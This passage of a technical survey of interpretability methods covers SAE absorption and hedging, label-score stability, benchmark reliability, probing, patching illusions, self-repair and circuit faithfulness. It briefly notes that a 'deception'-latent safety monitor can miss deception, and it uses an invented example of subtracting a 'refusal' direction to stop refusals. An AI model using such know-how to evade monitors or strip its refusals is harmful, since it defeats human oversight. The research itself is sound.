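Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only in the presence of another (the general one), absorption appeared between those two and the others were unaffected. If the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, or the general feature varied in strength, absorption was often partial, and the latent for the general feature was only weakly active when both were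 present.

The researchers also traced the case of "short" in the real model. The "short" latent's direction had about a fifth of the main S latent's similarity to the probe, but the latent was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed about as much S information. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but when they first removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

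Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure counts only cases in which a single latent clearly takes over and the main latent is completely off, so it probably underestimates the problem. A safety monitor that relies on a "deception" latent could miss a common kind of deception because that kind has its own latent, which leaves the "deception" latent inactive.

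### What happens when the dictionary is too small

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but worsens hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this fault, which occurs when an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own. If two features tend to occur together, a latent for one of them picks up part of the other.

The simplest case is an SAE with one latent. Suppose *s* occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with *t* on 5%. A latent that points along *s* fails to reconstruct *t* on that 5%, so the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the latent towards *t* makes the reconstruction slightly worse on the many inputs with *s* alone but much better on the few with both. If the latent uses the same direction to encode and decode, the error is lowest, at 0.038, when that direction is *s* plus about 0.24 of *t*. This calculation omits the penalty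 and the SAE's fixed offset, but it agrees well with the experiment, in which the latent's similarity to *t* was about a quarter of its similarity to *s*.

Absorption comes from the sparsity requirement, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging in this example, because *t* never occurs without *s*, so the mixed latent is active no more often than a pure one. When the two features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative amount of *t* instead.

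To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it and checked whether the old latents had moved along the new latents' directions. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, reduce absorption but show more hedging because their innermost dictionaries are small.

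No dictionary size avoids both problems. A researcher can train SAEs of several sizes and check whether the latent keeps its meaning. She can also find exceptions to the latent's label by testing the latent on a full list of cases the label should cover, as Chanin and colleagues did with first letters.

### How stable a label's score is

A high automated interpretability score doesn't settle whether a label is right, because the score also depends on choices made in the pipeline that produces it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed four of these choices in turn: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels. They did this for about 250 latents each from SAEs on two open language models, Pythia-160m and Apertus-8B.

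They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between latents}}{\text{variance between latents} + \text{variance within a latent}}$$

Suppose the variance in scores is 0.01 between latents and 0.03 for a single latent when the pipeline changes. The ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 0.25, so a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between latents. The researchers call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good.

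They compared four ways of scoring. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how active the latent is on each token. In detection, it decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. Purity measures whether the most active passages contain the labelled concept. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

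| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples drawn | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

All the scores were unreliable when a different set of examples was drawn, even though the choice of draw is arbitrary. An estimated intraclass correlation (ICC) of about zero or slightly below means that a latent's score on one draw does not help predict its score on another. Disagreement between text collections is harder to interpret, because some latents really are specific to one kind of text. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text.

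Average scores hid most of this variation. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections, but the ranking of individual latents changed. Except under fuzzing, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as little as two random lists of ten out of 250 would, which is 0.4 latents on average. A researcher who picks the best-scoring latents to study or steer with is therefore choosing partly by luck. Comparing the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because their wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

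Averaging over several draws would help with some scores. Raising an ICC to 0.75 would take about 14 draws from 0.18 and about 40 from 0.07, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result from psychological testing. Averaging may not help at all for simulation and purity, since there was no sign of a lasting difference to recover.

The type of SAE accounted for little of the variation. For simulation on Pythia, it accounted for less than 7% of the variance, while the choice of which examples to draw accounted for 59%. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices matter more than SAE design in every test. Their comparison favours this result because it adds together four pipeline sources of variance and compares the total with SAE type alone, but in the simulation case the draw of examples outweighed SAE type by itself. They used one language model for all the scoring,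 so changing the scorer would add more variation.

### Whether benchmarks can rank SAEs

Researchers often use SAEBench, a set of tests, to decide which SAE to trust. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these tests and found that two, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR), should not be used. TPP ablates the latents that matter most to a probe for one category, such as one profession, and measures whether this damages that probe more than the probes for other categories. SCR trains a deliberately biased probe, for example on data in which all doctors are male, then ablates the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

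Chanin trained four SAEs and tested them at intervals during training. When the test ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on. Taken at face value, this would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its usual setting of ten latents. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that matched the true features less well got higher SCR scores when many latents were ablated.

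TPP scores were also noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's own seed. With 50 latents ablated, the TPP scores had a mean of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. He treats a difference between two single runs as reliable only if it is at least about 3.93 times the standard deviation, which is 0.083 here. A score of 0.15 from a new SAE would therefore not have been reliable evidence of improvement.

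The automated interpretability test did much better here, with a mean of 0.839 and a threshold of 0.016. This is consistent with the unstable scores for individual latents, because SAEBench averages over many latents, which largely cancels their errors.

A test with little noise of its own may still fail to rank similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each with three seeds. On nine of the test settings, a different variant scored best with each seed. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. Different tests also gave nearly unrelated rankings of the similar SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs of very different designs. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing, which checks how well a few latents can classify text. It used 113 datasets, up from five in the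 original version.

### Why several explanations can fit the same evidence

Some of this variation is noise, which more data will reduce. Some of it comes from non-identifiability, which means that several explanations pass the tests. The seed, the text or the settings then determine which of them the researcher finds. More precise measurement doesn't fix this, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out what they are by measuring the sum more precisely.

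Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic. Two of them are

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B) \qquad\qquad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

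The two formulas always give the same final answer, but their steps can differ. When both inputs are 1, both bracketed expressions are true in the first formula and false in the second.

The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logical step. A neuron can allow several readings. Suppose its activation is *A* + *B*, which is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "*A* or *B*" if we count everything above 0.5 as "true", but "*A* and *B*" if we count only values above 1.5. They found about 536 consistent readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

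The researchers also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas and looking for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. They tested this causally by changing the neurons' activations and checking that the output changed as the formula predicted. They still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with other logical functions and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the formula search. None of the networks had exactly one explanation in the circuit search.

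The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately, and so does the same formula matched to different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out explanations. The researchers found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several functions at once, so richer tasks may allow fewer. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so the number of explanations that fit its behaviour is unknown.

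Researchers studying larger models estimate circuits from samples of inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report that a single component's measured effect varies considerably between inputs. Fast approximations add more noise, and small changes to the data or settings lead to very different circuits. A circuit's score also depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely reporting how stable circuits are.

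*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. In underspecification, the data are compatible with several explanations, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations are acceptable, for example by requiring a simpler probe. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Restricting the explanations would only hide some of these mechanisms, so researchers need more targeted interventions to separate them.

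### Whether different dictionaries can all be right

A defender of SAEs can accept all these results but argue that they matter little, because two different descriptions of the same activations can both be correct. For example, one SAE might divide the activations by letter and another by letter and case. Paulo and Belrose take a view of this kind and regard an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Méloux and colleagues mention the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict or control the model.

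This is a good reply to the claim that two SAEs with different latents must contradict each other, but it doesn't apply to every disagreement. The two formulations of mechanics always agree, whereas two circuits that fit the same test prompts may predict different answers on a new one, and then at most one of them is right. A label can also be wrong however we divide up the activations, as when a latent labelled "starts with S" is inactive on "short".

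A claim about a particular latent can remain true even if another seed produces no such latent. For example, the latent may still detect French with 90% accuracy on news, novels and chat messages, and changing it may still alter the model's output by a measured amount. Claims that depend on there being only one correct list of features do not hold when different seeds produce different latents. Examples are claims that a model has a certain number of features, that a certain latent *is* the model's concept of honesty, or that a certain circuit is *the* mechanism for a task.

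Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. The list would have to be complete, and two SAEs that share fewer than half of their latents cannot both provide a complete list.

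## Testing whether the model uses what the tool found

Finding the same latent with every seed and on every collection of text helps to establish that the information is present, but the latent may still have no effect on what the model does. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Even then, the change can create an effect that plays no part in the model's normal computation, or hide one that does.

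### Information a network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a successful probe shows that a network needed the information. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense. On one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% on a network of the same type trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

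Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on a lot of text. With randomly initialised embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but whether tense had varied in training still made no difference. In an artificial task, the networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this information, which was useless for the task.

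These networks were not transformers, and the result doesn't carry over directly to a language model. A model that predicts all kinds of text has some use for tense, so the question is whether it uses tense for the behaviour under study. The probe may also have detected something related that the networks did need, such as which verb a sentence contained.

### Erasing a property

If a model uses a property, erasing that property should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting a direction *u* of length 1 from an activation *x* means replacing *x* with

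$$x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

Any large deletion might damage the model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. Erasing information about broad parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random deletion lowered it only to 89.7%. Erasing information about where phrases start did BERT no harm, even though a probe could detect phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the most common label. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property affected BERT, although six is a small sample for a correlation.

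The result for phrase starts has two limits. The researchers erased the information near BERT's output, so earlier layers might already have used it. The result also holds only for text in which BERT can see the word it has to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletion did.

A more serious problem is how much the method deletes. To erase grammatical roles, such as subject and object, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions. Removing that many at random left BERT with only 12.3% accuracy. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the test and compares this method with two newer ones. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, running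 from the average of all the other activations to the average for that label. LEACE deletes equally few directions and guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each deletion. The intact model's accuracy is 94.1%.

| What was deleted | Grammatical role | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes: property | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
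| Repeated probes: random | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection: property | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Mean projection: random | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE: property | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| LEACE: random | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With the original method, random deletion did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases, so the large drop for grammatical roles was not evidence that BERT uses them. The two newer methods do provide such evidence, but they show a much smaller effect, 7 to 15 percentage points instead of 85. Their results for grammatical roles differ by a factor of two, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

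Erasing a property may also erase others that go with it. To check for this, both groups of researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy on the grammatical-role test rose to 96.8% after mean projection, compared with 87.1% after the original method, so the original method had destroyed information that the labels could not replace. The score after mean projection is higher than the intact model's 94.1%, which is consistent with Elazar and colleagues' finding that adding labels and retraining improves even an undamaged BERT by 3 to 4 points.

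A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to where a model uses a property. *LEACE* (2023) reports that erasing part-of-speech information from BERT had an effect mainly in layer 11, although linear probes read it best from earlier layers. All of these methods remove only what a linear probe can find, so a small effect could mean that the model stores the property in another form.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

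SAEs raise the same problem as probes. A standard SAE learns from the activations of one layer, and its training objective does not account for what later layers do with them. Its latents may therefore describe patterns in the activations that the model's later computation does not depend on.

Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", but every object would then activate two latents. If it instead learns "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", each object activates only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours the combinations, even though no later layer uses "red square" as a category.

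An SAE can also learn directions that the rest of the model doesn't use. Imagine ten neurons that compute *x*² from a number *x*. The next layer uses only a single weighted sum of their activations, which equals *x*². The activations may also vary along the nine directions at right angles to that sum's weights, but this variation doesn't affect the result. Which direction matters depends on the next layer's weights, so it can't be determined from the activations alone. Braun and colleagues' ordinary SAE wasted hundreds of latents in much the same way.

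This argument shows that the two kinds of feature can differ, but not how often they do. Training shapes a model's activations to suit its later layers, so many strong patterns in the activations are probably useful to the model. A feature that the model doesn't use can still work in a monitor if it detects the right cases. Analysing the weights alone has the opposite weakness, because it may show that a layer separates A from B without showing what A and B are. Transcoders and end-to-end SAEs take more of the model's computation into account, but their latents could still combine features that the model uses separately.

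*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) reports a related problem in models that classify images. Researchers often apply such a model's final classifier to each patch of an image to see where the model has recognised an object. In one standard vision transformer, patches on the object scored higher for the correct label than the background did in 98% of images. In another accurate model, this happened in only 1.4%. Most of these final classifiers learn to read a separate summary token rather than the patches, so a model can classify well even if applying its classifier to the patches doesn't give meaningful scores.

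### How activation patching works and what changes the result

Activation patching tests use more directly. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
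3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one saved activation in place, and measure how far the output moves back towards "Paris".

A common measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, and here the difference is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The effect of a patch is then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

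If the difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after patching, the effect is 0.5, and the patched model gives both cities the same probability.

Zhang and Nanda found that several choices affect which parts of a model seem important. One is how to corrupt the prompt. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" instead of swapping in another landmark. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap.

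To find out why swapping names and adding noise gave different results, Zhang and Nanda studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified attention heads, called name movers, that attend to the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to Mary. After a swap, they attended to the names in the same way with the roles reversed, but after noise they split their attention, with 26% on Mary and 21% on John. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers brought back the full logit difference after a swap but only half of it after noise. Noise had apparently stopped the model's usual mechanism from working. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible but call their evidence on this point tentative.

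The choice of output measure also affects which heads are detected. Two heads in this circuit work against the correct answer, so restoring them should lower the probability of "Mary". But that probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so it could fall by at most that much. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here required a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022 and so went undetected. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

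The choice of which word to corrupt also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of John, but nearly every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first mention of both names. In tests with noise, patching several neighbouring layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. Such a peak measures the layers' combined effect, so it doesn't show that any one of them is important.

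Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the model needs a part to produce its answer. Suppose a model answers "Paris" if either of two parts signals France. Restoring one part in the corrupted run is enough to bring back "Paris", but corrupting one part in the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both signals, restoring one part is not enough, but corrupting one part removes the answer. A report that a part "matters" should therefore include the direction of the patch.

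### The subspace illusion

Patching a whole layer replaces all of the layer's activations, so researchers often patch along a single direction instead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on some prompts and −1 on others, but later layers ignore it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 on every prompt. To patch from an activation *a*′ into an activation *a* along a direction *v* of length 1, we calculate

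$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \big((a' - a) \cdot v\big)\,v$$

With *a* = (1, 0), *a*′ = (−1, 0) and *v* = (1, 1)/√2, the dot product of *a*′ − *a* with *v* is −√2. Multiplying this by *v* gives (−1, −1), and adding the result to *a* gives a patched activation of (0, −1). The second coordinate has changed from 0 to −1, which changes the output. Patching along either coordinate alone would not have changed the output. Patching along the diagonal does because it turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second.

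Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The model needs information about which name came first. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, so they used optimisation to find the direction in this MLP that, when patched, best made the model behave as if the names had swapped places. Patching along it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7% on average.

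Two tests suggested that the model didn't normally use this route. Patching the entire MLP activation, which includes the direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The researchers also removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. This part can't affect the output by itself, but without it the patch reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. They found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

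A direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Patching along it changed the model's answer in 74.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% for patching the whole residual stream at that token. Patching still changed the answer in 63.1% of cases after the researchers removed the part of the direction that the three name movers can't read. The residual stream is less prone to the illusion because all information at that token has to pass through it.

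The illusion also affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in single MLPs along which patching made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They showed that such patches are closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one MLP's weights. This may explain why, as Hase and colleagues reported in 2023, ROME also works in layers that don't appear to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the fact is stored.

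### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They argue that the patches reveal how the network represents information across many neurons. Activations naturally vary along directions that later weights map to zero, so even a good direction may have a component with no effect on those weights' output.

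Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. For an input *x*, its three hidden neurons hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The third neuron clearly carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But when they remove the part of that neuron's direction that the output weights ignore, patching raises the output only to 1.8. Because this is just 20% of the original change, the test would wrongly reject the third neuron.

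Their calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length of about 0.45, whereas a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 makes the output 5 again, so the claim in a footnote to the reply that rescaling would increase the loss is wrong. But the test still fails in this network, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has only one output, so removing the ignored part always leaves the same direction. The MLP output in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so different directions can leave different remainders, and the test is more informative.

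Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, even though the model gets 91.6% of these prompts right. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, since they reached about 85% in a study of another model. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of nearly half the logit difference is large for one component, because three such components together would change the answer. Both can be right, because the direction influences the scores but doesn't control the answer by itself.

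The deeper disagreement is about what counts as the model's own route. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the illusory and real directions is artificial in the three-neuron network, because rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the real one. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The distinction may not matter to someone who wants to control the output. But if someone claims that the layer 8 MLP supplies the model with information about which name came first, then the failure of patching the whole MLP to have the predicted effect is a serious problem.

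When a claim is based on a single direction, readers can ask for the results of patching the whole component, and of patching the direction after removing the part the model ignores and rescaling the rest. It also helps to know how much the part that drives the output varies on ordinary prompts. If it hardly varies, the patch has probably activated something the model rarely uses.

### Self-repair

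Ablation can also make an important component look idle. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that removing a component of a large language model can activate later components that normally do little, and these then do some of the removed component's work. This is called the hydra effect. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup name movers, which behave somewhat like the main ones.

Suppose a name mover head contributes 3 of a 3.5 logit difference, and a backup head contributes nothing. When a researcher ablates the name mover, the backup head adds 2.5, so the difference falls only to 3. She might conclude that the name mover contributes 0.5. If she repeats the ablation while holding the backup head at its normal activation, the difference falls to 0.5, which shows the name mover's full contribution of 3.

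Both numbers are correct. The name mover supplied 3 units in the normal run, yet the model would do nearly as well without it. The first number is needed to explain how the model produced an answer, and the second to judge whether deleting the head would remove a behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats self-repair as a form of overdetermination. Holding other parts fixed doesn't help detect another form, in which two parts already do the same job in the normal run. A researcher has to remove both parts at once to detect it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and larger models have far more. A practical shortcut is to ablate one part, see which later parts change their contribution most, and then ablate those together with the first. Researchers should not rule out a part because ablating it changes nothing until they have made such a check.

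### Controls for steering

Steering can easily produce a large effect, because a big enough vector will disrupt almost any behaviour. Zhang and Nanda warn that their concern about noise applies to every method that puts a model into states that did not occur in training, including ablation.

A dose curve helps separate a specific effect from general damage. The researcher steers with vectors of several lengths and measures both the behaviour and the model's loss on ordinary text. She also needs a control, such as adding the directions of randomly chosen latents from the same SAE, scaled to the same length and applied at the same layer and tokens. In the following invented example, she subtracts a direction labelled "refusal" and counts how often the model fails to refuse harmful requests.

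| Length of vector | No refusal: "refusal" direction | No refusal: random latents | Loss with "refusal" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 40% | 6% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 80% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 16 | 85% | 75% | 4.5 |

At a length of 4, the effect is specific to the chosen direction, and the model still predicts text normally. At 16, random latents do almost as well, and the high loss suggests that many of the answers are nonsense, which this measure counts as a failure to refuse. The 85% result is therefore the weakest evidence, even though it is the most dramatic. The same controls apply when a researcher edits the text from a natural language autoencoder and steers with the vector rebuilt from the edited text.

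Completely random vectors are a weaker control than random latents, because Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest that a meaningless direction taken from real activations could still beat a random vector. One control direction is also too few, because the chosen direction has to beat at least 19 random latents to pass at the 5% level, as in the test against random networks.

The researcher should also compare the full steered activations with those that occur on ordinary text, because an activation that no prompt produces can still have an ordinary value along the steered direction. In the two-coordinate example, the patched activation (0, −1) and the real activation (−1, 0) have the same value along the diagonal, about −0.71, but no prompt produces (0, −1).

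A failed steering experiment doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues as an example of directions that classify activations accurately but don't reliably change behaviour when used for steering. The direction that best separates two groups of activations may not be the one that later layers use. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer, or later parts of the model may have compensated for the change.

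## Testing whether a simplified circuit works the way the model does

Patching and steering can show that a model uses a piece of information, but not that it follows the steps an explanation describes. Different steps can lead to the same answer. For example, selection sort and bubble sort return the same list for every input. To sort 3, 2, 1, selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it with the first, which gives 1, 2, 3 in one swap. Bubble sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, so it passes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 first. Someone who mistakes one method for the other will wrongly predict the result if the program stops after one swap.

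Most tests of circuits look only at the final output, so a circuit can pass them and still describe the wrong method.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In circuit research, faithfulness also has a narrower meaning, as the name of a particular score:

$$\text{circuit faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

*F*(*M*) is the full model's score on a task, *F*(*C*) is the score after ablating everything outside the circuit, and *F*(∅) is the score after ablating everything. If these are 3.5, 3.0 and 0.5, circuit faithfulness is (3.0 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 0.83.

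The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small for the task with Mary and John, called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described 26 attention heads that carry out this task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that. The circuit therefore achieved 87% of the model's performance, which is also its circuit faithfulness if the fully ablated score is zero.

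A high score doesn't mean that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one copy has a faithfulness of 1. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness, in which the circuit and the model must remain similar after the same parts are removed from both. For every set *K* of parts in the circuit, the following difference should be small:

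$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example, removing the first copy from both leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still answers correctly.

There are about 67 million ways to choose a set from 26 heads, so the researchers tested only a sample. The differences were small when they removed random sets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they built sets one head at a time, looking for the most damaging ones, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit was therefore incomplete, which testing only random sets would have missed.

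They also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads, which take over when name movers fail, and the heads that work against the right answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. Anyone choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have picked the worse explanation.

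Minimality is the requirement that a circuit contain no unnecessary parts. For each part *v*, there should be some set *K* for which removing *v* as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose a favourable *K* for each head and some of the effects were small.

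### How the method of ablation changes the score

To ablate everything outside a circuit, researchers must choose what to replace it with. Wang and colleagues used average activations over prompts with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar of the sentence but removed the information about which name occurred twice.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average. It rose substantially when they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads. When they ablated connections using averages and the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median was well over 100%, even though this version best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Ablating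 at every token position lowered the score again.

The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing separately for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found that this second method gave substantially higher scores. On a few prompts, the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit and the model disagree on many prompts.

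The normalised score can also be far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how language models read ambiguous sentences, reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in a small Pythia model and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the answer more strongly than the model does, not that the circuit is especially good. This may happen because the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the answer.

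The same circuit can do well under one ablation method and badly under another. Suppose a head outside the circuit writes a signal meaning "a name comes next" on every prompt, and the circuit's heads are only a fifth as effective without it. Mean ablation preserves the signal because it is the same on every prompt, but zero ablation deletes it.

| | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
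| Circuit | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| Everything ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit faithfulness | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names once it is going to produce one, but not why it produces a name at all.

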